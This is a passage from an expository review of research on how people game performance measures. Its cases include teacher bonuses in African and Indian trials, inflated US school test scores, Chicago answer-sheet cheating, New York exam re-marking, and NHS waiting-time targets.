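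Daniel Gilligan and colleagues tried percentile pay with sixth-grade maths teachers in 302 rural schools in Uganda. Some schools there protect their average by pushing weak pupils out before the grade 7 leaving exam, a form of case selection with serious consequences for the children. According to a summary by Mbiti and colleagues, the bonus had almost no effect on test scores overall (0.01 SD) but raised scores on grade-level material by 0.11 SD in schools with textbooks. Gilligan and colleagues also found that attendance two school years later rose from 56% to 60%, though no bonus depended on it by then. A scheme that counted every pupil seems to have kept some children in school, a benefit that test scores alone would not have shown.

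### Combining results with observed teaching in Rwanda

Clare Leaver and colleagues (2021) tested a broader formula in 164 Rwandan primary schools. Half of a teacher's rating came from pupils' results, calculated by percentile, and half from the teacher's presence, lesson preparation and classroom teaching. The top fifth of teachers in each district received a bonus worth about 15% of annual salary. Teachers in the comparison schools received a smaller fixed payment, so that extra income alone would not explain any difference between the groups.

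In the second year, the bonus raised pupils' learning by 0.16 SD because teachers put in more effort. Teacher presence was about 8 percentage points higher and observers rated classroom teaching higher, but lesson preparation did not improve. Bonuses tied only to test scores had not reduced teacher absence in Kenya, India or Tanzania. The Rwandan bonus probably did so because its formula paid for presence directly. The trial did not test a bonus based only on test scores, so it cannot show how much the broader formula added.

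Leaver and colleagues also randomly varied which contract they advertised to applicants, which let them test whether performance pay attracts people who care more about money than about teaching, as critics often fear. Recruits who had applied for the bonus contract behaved somewhat more selfishly in a money-sharing game, but they were at least as effective in the classroom.

### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

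School trials have mostly found that students' results in unrewarded subjects hold steady or improve. By contrast, Fuhai Hong and colleagues (2018) offered 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each additional unit they produced but nothing for quality, which the researchers also recorded. Among workers on a flat base wage, output rose substantially and quality fell sharply, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when two tasks compete for effort. Among those already on piece rates, output rose only a little and quality did not change.

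The piece-rate workers may have been favouring quantity long before the experiment began, so their steady quality does not show that paying by the piece is harmless. A trial measures only the effect of adding a reward to existing ones. In a school system that already ranks schools by exam results, for example, a new bonus might appear to cause little gaming because teachers already do so much of it.

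### Teaching people to game a scoring rule

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight encouraged gaming in an experiment with about 1,500 people in Kenya, where some lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. An app recorded how participants used their smartphones, with their consent. The researchers first paid people to change individual habits, such as how many texts they sent, to learn how hard each change was. They then offered participants money if a scoring rule classified them as, for example, high earners based on their phone use, and told some of them how the rule worked.

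A standard rule, fitted to behaviour from before anyone had a reason to game it, became less accurate once people had one. The researchers' alternative accounted for how easily people could change each habit, and it predicted better than the standard rule when participants knew the formula. This supports the theoretical case for making a rule robust to manipulation instead of keeping it secret. But the researchers could measure in advance how hard the rule was to game, on the same kind of people and over a short period. If someone later wrote a program to send texts automatically, those estimates would be out of date and the rule would need refitting.

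### How large the gaming was, and what short trials leave open

Three of the school trials allow a direct comparison between rewarded and unrewarded tests after two years. The effects below are in standard deviations, and the Kenyan figures cover only pupils who sat the tests.

| Scheme | Rewarded tests | Unrewarded tests | Effect on unrewarded tests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
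| Kenya, school prizes | 0.14 | English and maths | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |
| Andhra Pradesh, bonus for gains | 0.22 | Science | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Andhra Pradesh, bonus for gains | 0.22 | Social studies | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Tanzania, pay for skills | 0.22 | Maths and Kiswahili | 0.095 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Tanzania, percentile pay | 0.13 | Maths and Kiswahili | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

When the rewarded and unrewarded tests covered the same subjects, the gain on the unrewarded test ranged from zero to a little over two-fifths of the gain on the rewarded one. Score inflation could account for much of the difference, although in Tanzania pupils' effort on the day of the test could explain all of it. None of the schemes clearly lowered an unrewarded score. An evaluator who relied only on the rewarded results would have overestimated how much pupils learned, but could reasonably have concluded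 that they were no worse off.

Researchers caught little outright cheating. In Kenya, teachers at one of the 50 prize schools colluded with exam monitors, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman report two cases in the second year of their trial. They also cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay had no effect on learning. Besides being gamed, a bonus can fail because people ignore it or cannot see how to earn it.

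Teachers may need time to learn how to game a scheme. In Kenya, Andhra Pradesh and Tanzania, the effect on the rewarded measure was larger in the second year than in the first. This increase could reflect better teaching, better gaming or both. The gap between the two Tanzanian tests hardly changed between the two years. In Kenya a gap appeared only in the second year, but the charity had also changed its own test from multiple choice to mostly written answers, so the delay may be unrelated to teachers' experience. Muralidharan later followed part of the Indian scheme for five years, and *Pay by Design* describes the effects as large and long-lasting. This one case does not rule out slower kinds of gaming elsewhere.

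The stakes were also modest. In most of these schemes, a teacher who missed a bonus lost at most a few weeks' pay and did not risk dismissal or the closure of the school. Doubling the prizes had no significant effect in the Chinese trial, but even the larger prize was a reward for doing well, and fear of losing a job may affect people differently.

The tests in these trials were unusually secure, too. In Andhra Pradesh five outside examiners visited each school, checked pupils' identities and sent the papers to a supervised centre for marking the same day. Each year's testing cost about 5,000 rupees per school, compared with 6,000 to 10,000 for the bonuses. A government that adopted the scheme could save most of the testing cost by letting teachers test their own pupils, but the trial's results would then be a poor guide to how much cheating to expect.

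## School test records under high stakes

The field trials mostly offered teachers a modest bonus, and outsiders often ran the tests. In many American school systems from the 1990s on, officials used test scores to decide which schools to sanction and which pupils could graduate, while teachers often handled the papers themselves. These systems were not experiments, but they produced millions of scores. Researchers have found gaming in them by comparing the scores with something they should match if nobody games: results on another test of the same skills, results on other questions in the same test, or the smooth curve that scores normally follow.

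### State tests against a national one

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test given to samples of pupils in most states. Each pupil answers only some of the questions and no school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to coach for it. That makes it a convenient low-stakes comparison for the exams that states use to reward and punish schools.

In the early 1990s Kentucky began paying schools whose results on a new state test improved, and scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a RAND report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had really learned more. It found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about 0.75 standard deviations in two years, while Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a national test, did not rise at all.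 In maths, gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on NAEP. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

The stakes were even higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and the results affected the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Fourth-grade reading scores on the test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 SD from 1994 to 1998, depending on the ethnic group. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, which were 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for pupils of colour. NAEP scores had also risen nationally. Black and Hispanic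 pupils were catching up fast with white pupils on the state test but hardly at all on NAEP.

Maths was a partial exception. Texas fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend, although gains on the state test were larger over a slightly later period. Eighth-graders improved only slightly more than pupils elsewhere.

These findings came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. A few months earlier, another RAND team, under David Grissmer, had praised the state's NAEP results. Grissmer's team had asked how Texas pupils compared with similar pupils in other states, while Klein's team mainly asked whether the state test could be trusted. Texas could therefore have had both good schools and inflated state test scores, although the two teams' findings seemed contradictory and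 Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated them as in direct conflict.

Some of the gap could exist because pupils didn't try hard on NAEP, as with any low-stakes comparison test. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should be about the same each year, so it should not hide an improvement. That is reasonable for NAEP, but pupils may also have tried harder on the *state* test as its stakes rose. Some of the gap would then reflect effort, as it may have in Tanzania.

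Brian Jacob made a similar comparison within one city in a 2005 article. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who did badly on a commercial test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Scores on that test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities, but scores on the lower-stakes state test showed no comparable gain. Jacob also found that teachers gave less attention to science and social studies, which did not count.

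### Questions that teachers could predict

Texas wrote a new test every year and published the old one, but the format and content changed little, so each test was a good guide to the next. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak studied such predictability in a 2014 article, using results for individual questions on the maths and English tests of three states. Each state had a long list of standards, the specific skills its pupils were supposed to learn. A few standards regularly accounted for a large share of the marks, and others never appeared. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years.

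This fits with teachers shifting effort within a subject towards the tested skills, though test writers may also favour skills that teachers everywhere consider important and would teach well anyway. Like Lazear's pupil who learns only the announced topics, these pupils may have known the rest of the curriculum less well than their scores suggested. That also helps explain why scores often fall when a state replaces its test.

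### Pupils near the pass mark, and pupils left out of the count

The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils every year and to intervene in schools where too few reached a "proficient" score. Hout and Elliott (2011) point out in *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* that such a measure responds only to pupils near the cutoff.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for the resulting threshold effect in Chicago. In 2002 the new law suddenly attached stakes to an existing Illinois test. They compared fifth-graders who took the test that year with those who had taken it a year earlier and had done equally well in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range scored higher than their predecessors, but the weakest did not, and the results for the strongest were mixed. The pattern was similar after Chicago's own reform of 1996. A school's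 pass rate would not have shown how uneven the gains were.

Schools can also influence which pupils' scores count. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that after Florida began rating schools by test results, schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which at the time kept their scores out of the rating. In Texas, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found more exemptions at schools where exemptions could improve the rating. A pupil who moves into special education may get useful help there, so the records alone cannot show whether a particular decision was wrong. But pupils' needs do not easily explain why disability classifications increased after the ratings began.

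Suspensions provide clearer evidence, because researchers can compare pupils involved in the same incident. Figlio found that Florida schools generally suspended low scorers for longer than high scorers. The gap widened around test days, but only in the grades being tested. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), also cite evidence that some schools tried to get pupils to eat more calories on test days.

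The same thing happens outside the United States. In a 2020 article on Chile, José Ignacio Cuesta, Felipe González and Cristián Larroulet found that low-performing pupils were underrepresented on national test days. This gaming made some schools look better than they were, misled parents choosing a school, and caused officials to misdirect public programmes.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

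Falsification is harder to find because people try to hide it. Jacob and Levitt looked for it in Chicago pupils' answers to every question on the Iowa test, covering grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. Teachers and administrators collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them for scoring.

The method looks for two signs in the same class. The first is a jump in scores that later disappears, because pupils whose answers somebody has changed know no more than before. For every class, Jacob and Levitt rank the average gain this year and the same pupils' gain the following year, from 0 for the smallest in the city to 1 for the largest. They then calculate

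score fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class whose gains rank at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.71. If a good teacher produces the same first-year gain and the pupils' gains rank at 0.60 the year after, the total is only 1.06.

The second sign is an odd pattern of answers. A hurried cheat is likely to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils. Jacob and Levitt first use pupils' backgrounds and their earlier and later scores to predict how likely each pupil was to give each answer. They then rank classes on four measures and add up the squares of the ranks:

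- how unlikely the most suspicious block of identical answers to consecutive questions is;
- how closely pupils' answers agree across the whole test;
- whether the agreement is much stronger on some questions than on others, as it would be if somebody altered only those;
- whether pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right, compared with others who have the same total score.

Either sign can arise by chance or through good teaching, so Jacob and Levitt estimate how often the two would coincide in honest classes. Across the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the two signs are only weakly related. Among the most suspicious classes, the share with a large jump and fall in scores rises sharply. Jacob and Levitt extend the weak relationship to these classes and count only the excess above it as cheating.

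By this method, cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, and in about 4% to 5% of classes each year on at least one of four tests. They consider these figures a minimum. When they changed six consecutive answers on real answer sheets for half a class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4%. When they instead simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method wrongly flagged only 2% of cases.

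In 2002 the Chicago school system let them check these results by retesting more than 100 classes under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in test points.

| Classes | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
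| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The suspected classes lost all their extra gain in reading and most of it in maths. The classes with large gains but normal answers kept nearly all of theirs, which suggests that their teachers had taught well. An evaluator who suspected every unusually large gain would have accused those teachers too.

Cheating was also more common when the stakes were higher or it was easier to do. After 1996, each of Chicago's two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point in classes with weak pupils, a large increase from an average of 1.1%. Classes with average or stronger pupils showed no such increase. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' tests were about 50% more likely to cheat. The rate was 65% lower in mixed-grade classes, where cheating would have meant dealing with two different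 tests.

Falsification on this scale had little effect on the citywide average. The most suspicious classes lost about 16 points in reading on the retest. If 2% of classes had inflated their scores by that much, they would have raised Chicago's average reported gain by about a third of a point. Most of the gap between Chicago's two tests must therefore have had other causes, such as coaching and pupils' effort. Falsification did more harm to the pupils whose scores hid how far behind they were, and to honest teachers who looked worse beside their colleagues.

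### Re-marking near-misses in New York

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, date from 1878. During most of the 2000s, a pupil needed at least 55 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for a better one. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. In maths and science, they had to mark a paper again if it scored between 60 and 64.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million of these exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. It estimated how many papers should have fallen at each score by fitting a smooth curve to the scores away from the two pass marks, 55 and 65. Too few papers scored just below each pass mark, and too many scored at or just above it. The shortage and the surplus were about the same size, as they would be if markers had moved papers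 across the line. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

Markers had raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or nearly 6% of all core exams. Because each paper needed only a few extra marks, this would have increased the average score by about 0.2 points out of 100. An evaluator watching the average would not have noticed the change, even though it made the pass rate badly misleading.

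Teachers who were only correcting mistakes in a second marking would sometimes have lowered a score, and would have had no reason to stop exactly at the pass mark. In maths and science, nearly all the surplus was at exactly 55 or 65. Tests for younger pupils in the same city, which the state marked centrally, had no bulge at the pass mark.

Dee and colleagues think many teachers were sparing pupils the consequences of a narrow failure, and that doing so had become normal. The teachers were apparently not trying to protect their schools or earn bonuses. Markers raised 60% of near-misses in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for rating schools began, and 42% in 2008 to 2010, when both were in force. The rate was almost the same in schools with good and bad ratings, and slightly lower in schools that an experiment had randomly chosen for staff bonuses tied partly to Regents results.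 The practice also depended on particular teachers, persisting strongly in departments where the staff stayed and hardly at all where they had all left.

Raising scores out of kindness was still gaming, because it raised the measure without any more learning. The share of near-misses that were raised varied from 24% at a school near the bottom of the range to 56% at one near the top. Within schools, markers were less likely to help pupils with a record of poor behaviour or many absences.

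New York may differ from Chicago, where cheating grew when officials threatened schools, because the acts involved were different. Altering a pupil's answer sheet is plainly misconduct, but finding one more mark in an essay is much easier to justify when the rules or local habit call for a second reading. The Regents exams had also always carried high stakes for pupils, so New York is no evidence that teachers would inflate scores when nothing depended on them.

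After newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011, the state banned re-marking. It then told schools to stop marking their own pupils' papers. The city tried central marking in about half its high schools before extending it to all. The table shows the share of near-misses that markers raised to 65.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
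| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Schools mark and re-mark |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | State bans re-marking |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Pilot schools' papers go to central marking |
| 2013 | None detected | None detected | All papers go to central marking |

The ban removed about four-fifths of the problem, even though it was only an instruction and the same teachers kept marking. Central marking then eliminated the rest. Nobody tried central marking without the ban, so we don't know what effect central marking would have alone. Indonesia and India have since tried other ways of securing exams.

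### What a false pass did for pupils

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues measure how the extra marks affected the pupils who got them. They compared pupils who scored around the pass mark before and after 2011 with pupils who scored a little higher, whom the reforms should not have affected. A false pass made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, an increase of about a fifth, but 9.8 points less likely to complete the requirements for the most advanced diploma, a fall of about a quarter.

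The likely reason is that failing made pupils study. When the extra marks stopped, the share of pupils in this range who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points. Two years later the shortfall was only 11 points, because most of those who failed had retaken the exam and passed. The share who eventually scored 75 or more rose by about 4 points. Passing too early had therefore held back pupils who might otherwise have gone on to harder courses, though the diploma mattered more for those close to dropping out.

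Other studies that Dee and colleagues summarise also disagree about whether inflated scores help pupils. In Sweden, pupils whose teachers inflated a test score later got between half a year and a year more education. When Romania put cameras in its exam rooms, fraud fell, and so did the share of poor pupils who reached college. But another study found that pupils from middle schools where staff had cheated were more likely to drop out of high school. An inflated score may help a pupil get past a barrier, but it may do harm if it only hides the pupil's need for teaching.

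The value of a false pass also depends on whether the exam requirement was worth having. A National Research Council committee, in a report edited by Hout and Elliott, concluded that American exit exams reduced graduation rates by about 2 percentage points without raising achievement. If so, New York's markers were partly undoing the harm of a bad policy, though they did it secretly and only for some pupils.

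### Whether pupils learned more overall

Some researchers who documented gaming have also found benefits from test-based accountability, so evidence of gaming alone does not show that the policy failed. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, who also worked on the Regents study, used NAEP to estimate the effects of No Child Left Behind. Their comparison group was states that already held schools to account by test scores, where the law changed less. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by a little over 0.2 SD. Eighth-grade maths improved too, mainly among disadvantaged pupils, but reading did not. The maths gains are probably real because teachers had little reason to coach for NAEP, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide because states differ in many ways.

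The National Research Council committee, whose members included George Baker and Daniel Koretz, reviewed 15 programmes of test-based rewards and penalties, using low-stakes tests where it could. It estimated that school-level incentives like those of No Child Left Behind raised scores by about 0.08 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gains were mostly in elementary maths, and several other programmes had effects close to zero. Dee and Jacob's estimate is larger, but it is for the grade and subject where the law worked best, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

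Both estimates still rely on tests. David Deming and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring the goal by following Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. In high schools at risk of the lowest official rating, pupils scored higher on the state exam. Years later they were more likely to have attended college and finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. The pressure did some pupils lasting good, even though Texas's scores were inflated. In schools close to a *higher* rating, the pressure brought no benefit on average, and low-scoring pupils later had less education and lower earnings. These schools had placed more low-scoring pupils in special education, where their scores did not count.

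The same state, test and rating system therefore produced both improvement and harmful gaming. A failing school may have had to teach more pupils to pass, while a school already doing fairly well could reach the next rating by exempting a few pupils. In terms of the models, schools under the same rule differed in how hard gaming was compared with honest work.

### Gaming that leaves no trace

All these methods detect gaming by looking for unusual results, so they miss gaming that everybody does. If every marker in New York had added five points to every paper, the curve of scores would have shifted without forming a bulge. Jacob and Levitt rank Chicago's classes against one another, so a trick common to all of them would not affect the ranks. They did notice that in many classes nearly every pupil finished the test with a long string of the same letter, presumably because teachers had filled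 in the blanks or told pupils to. They left this out of their estimate because a teacher could call it ordinary exam advice.

The files are also poor evidence of who did what. Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether a teacher had changed the answers, read them out or taught from a stolen paper, or whether the principal was responsible. They did not have the answer sheets, which they might have checked for erasures. Researchers can also be right that scores are false but wrong about why. In southern Italy, Joshua Angrist and colleagues traced much of the manipulation to teachers who were saving themselves work when they copied pupils' answers onto official forms. In Atlanta, where a cheating scandal broke in 2009, investigators had to question the staff to find out who had changed the answers and why.

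## Records from hospitals, job programmes and police

Hospitals, job-training agencies and police forces, like many of the schools, keep the records that others use to judge them. But hospitals also record admissions and deaths, and the US government once ran a randomised trial of a job-training programme's effect on earnings. Researchers can therefore sometimes check whether the goal also advanced while people worked to raise the measure.

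### Star ratings in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began giving hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) a published rating of zero to three stars. It soon extended the ratings to ambulance services and other NHS organisations, known as trusts. Each rating combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets, such as maximum waiting times, counted most. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers of badly rated trusts risked dismissal, while well-rated trusts faced less inspection.

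Reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards services' star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

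Inspectors then examined the distribution of ambulance response times and found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show a spike in responses at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop, which strongly implies that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as faster than they were. Trusts also differed in which calls they counted. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, a range too wide for differences between patients to explain easily.

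Deliberate falsification of hospital waiting lists seems to have been less common. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from a hospital that met its target for new eye patients without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

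Bevan and Hood conclude that a "significant minority" of organisations gamed the targets, between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. The studies covered different kinds of gaming in different services, so this range does not estimate how common gaming was overall. Nobody audited the figures systematically. Patients' accounts suggest that the problem may have been wider. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Faulty memories or confusion about when the four hours began could explain some of the gap.

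### Whether patients waited less

Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the star ratings, so it offers a comparison. The research organisation OHE lists England's maximum wait for planned hospital treatment as 18 months in 2000, 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. By March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

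Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in long waits in England after 2001 with the change in Scotland over the same period. This removes the effect of any trend the two countries shared. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed that the targets reduced the share of patients with long waits. In later work the team looked for declines in less closely monitored parts of hospital care and found none.

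These results make it unlikely that the improvement was mostly false, though hospitals supplied the figures in both countries. In a BMJ debate, Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### What the four-hour limit did to patients

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this target to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the four-hour limit, more than twice the average payment for treating an emergency patient.

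Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million emergency visits from 2011 to 2013. The number of patients leaving the department had a very large spike just before four hours and then fell sharply. There were no good records from before the target and no exempt hospitals to compare with, so they used the shape of this curve to estimate what waits would have been without the target. Dee and colleagues used a similar method on New York's exam scores. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye assumed that the target did not affect waits of under three hours or over 400 minutes. Patients whose waits the target cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes sooner on average.

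Those patients also tended to be sicker than others who left within four hours, so moving them into that group would change its admission and death rates even if doctors treated everybody as before. Gruber and colleagues calculated how much of each change this shift could explain and attributed the rest to the target.

| Outcome for patients affected by the target | Estimated change | Change relative to the expected level |
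|---|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +5% |
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Cost of hospital stays over 30 days | +$126 | +5% |
| Death within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

Many of the extra admissions were gaming. Admitting a patient stopped the four-hour clock, and the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days spent in hospital. The limit also diverted effort, so that when several patients were close to four hours, new arrivals likely to need three to four hours themselves waited longer.

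Yet fewer patients died, and deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, even though admissions had not risen more for those diagnoses. When the wards were crowded, doctors could admit fewer extra patients, but the reduction in deaths was about the same. Gruber and colleagues infer that faster treatment saved the lives and that the extra admissions contributed little. By one year after the visit, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to about 3%. If the benefit lasted only that year, each year of life gained cost the government about $43,000, slightly above the usual British limit for a worthwhile treatment and well below typical American valuations of a year of life.

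A spike in departures just before a four-hour deadline can contain several kinds of behaviour. One doctor orders a scan an hour earlier because the deadline is approaching, which is what the target was meant to encourage. Another sends a patient to a ward after three hours and 55 minutes because no decision is ready. A clerk might record three hours and 59 minutes for a patient who left after four hours and ten. All three patients appear in the same spike, so only other evidence can distinguish the cases.

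Gruber and colleagues looked for falsified waiting times by checking the last digits of the recorded waits, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody is adjusting them. They estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and would presumably have avoided the fines if falsifying a few more records had been easy. The digit check could still miss false times that looked ordinary, such as waits measured from a late start.

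The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients whom hospitals hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours. They were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the true benefit larger. The estimate also takes hospitals' staff and computer systems as given, so it measures the effect of the deadline but not whatever the original campaign achieved by getting hospitals to hire staff or reorganise.

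### The dispute over cleaning the waiting list

The time limits still apply, but hospitals have missed the main ones for years, and the government has set easier interim targets. According to the Nuffield Trust's *NHS performance dashboard*, 23% of emergency patients waited more than four hours in March 2026, when the target was no more than 22%. For planned care, 92% of patients should wait no more than 18 weeks, a standard the NHS has not met since 2016. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines the government's pledge to meet it again by July 2029. Published rankings returned in September 2025, when NHS England, the body that runs the service, began publishing league tables of trusts. Trusts at the top get more freedom, and managers of those at the bottom could be paid less.

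The interim target for planned care was 65% within 18 weeks by March 2026, and the NHS met it. But HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reported that experts attributed most of that month's improvement to a record number of patients leaving the list without a recorded reason. Statisticians calculate this number as what is left over:

unreported removals = list at the start + new referrals − reported completions − list at the end

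Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that the list shrank in May 2025 even though hospitals reported only 86 completed cases for every 100 new referrals. Unreported removals from the list had averaged about 245,000 a month over the previous two financial years.

Hospitals check their waiting lists for patients who should be removed because they have died, had treatment elsewhere or appear twice. This is called *validation*, and the government pays for it. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a dossier that an opposition MP sent to the statistics regulator, gives the payment terms that ministers disclosed. NHS trusts received £33 for each case they closed above an agreed baseline. The payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, enough for nearly a million closures at that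 rate, but the health department says it does not hold a central count of how many cases validation removed.

NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that most unreported removals are gaming. They are not new, having made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. At least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved some hospital appointment or stay, compared with 87% of reported completions. Hospitals had recorded a reason for a small minority of unreported removals, and in 49% of those cases the patient had started treatment.

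But the same analysis weakens the government's defence. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* quotes a department spokesperson as saying that more than 85% of removals resulted from direct care. That is roughly the share of removals that hospitals report as completed, but only about half of reported completions are patients starting treatment. The rest include patients who declined treatment or died, and patients whose doctors decided not to treat them.

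Estimates of how much validation and similar removals shortened the list also conflict. Watson and Fisher found that reported care alone could not explain the fall, whereas Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributes to removals the much smaller share stated in its title. The choice of baseline may explain some of the difference. The list would have grown without any unreported removals, but there were 4.3 million of them in the last 18 months of the previous government and 4.6 million in the first 18 months of this one, so only the increase in removals, rather than their total, can help explain why the trend changed.

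The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) concluded that the figures meet its code of practice but do not clearly separate patients who received treatment from those removed without it, or show how many later rejoined the list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the March result was gaming. The Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reports that the list grew again in April. This could have happened because hospitals had rushed to close cases before the deadline or because they had put on extra clinics in March. The Health Foundation found that the NHS had missed its other four main targets for planned care, which suggests that effort went to the headline figure, although the other targets may have been harder to meet.

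### Choosing which patients count

In 2004 the NHS began tying about a quarter of British family doctors' income to measures such as the share of diabetic patients with well-controlled blood pressure. It let doctors exclude patients from their scores if a target was unsuitable for them, as with the terminally ill, or if they had ignored repeated invitations. This protected frail patients from unnecessary treatment, but it also gave doctors an easy way to raise their scores. If 70 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients meet the target, it scores 70%, but excluding 10 of the other 30 raises the score to 70 out of 90, or 78%.

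In a 2010 article, Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma looked for gaming of this kind among Scottish practices. Payment rose with the score only up to an upper threshold, so practices above the threshold gained nothing by excluding more patients. Practices below it in the first year increased their exclusions more in the second year than practices that had been above it. Medical need alone does not easily explain that difference, so some doctors were probably excluding patients for the money.

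The total effect was modest. In a separate study, Tim Doran and colleagues found that English practices typically excluded about 5% of patients in 2005–06, and that all exclusions, justified or not, accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost.

American heart surgeons could avoid difficult patients in a more harmful way, by not operating on them. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations for individual hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment leaves out. Bevan and Hood point out that when about 2% of patients die, a single death has a large effect on a surgeon's figures. At that rate, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and a third death would raise the rate by half.

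David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested the effect of these report cards in a 2003 article, comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. They studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choice of whom to operate on would not skew the results. After publication began, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before. The report cards also had a benefit, because the sickest patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. On balance, though, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the first few years.

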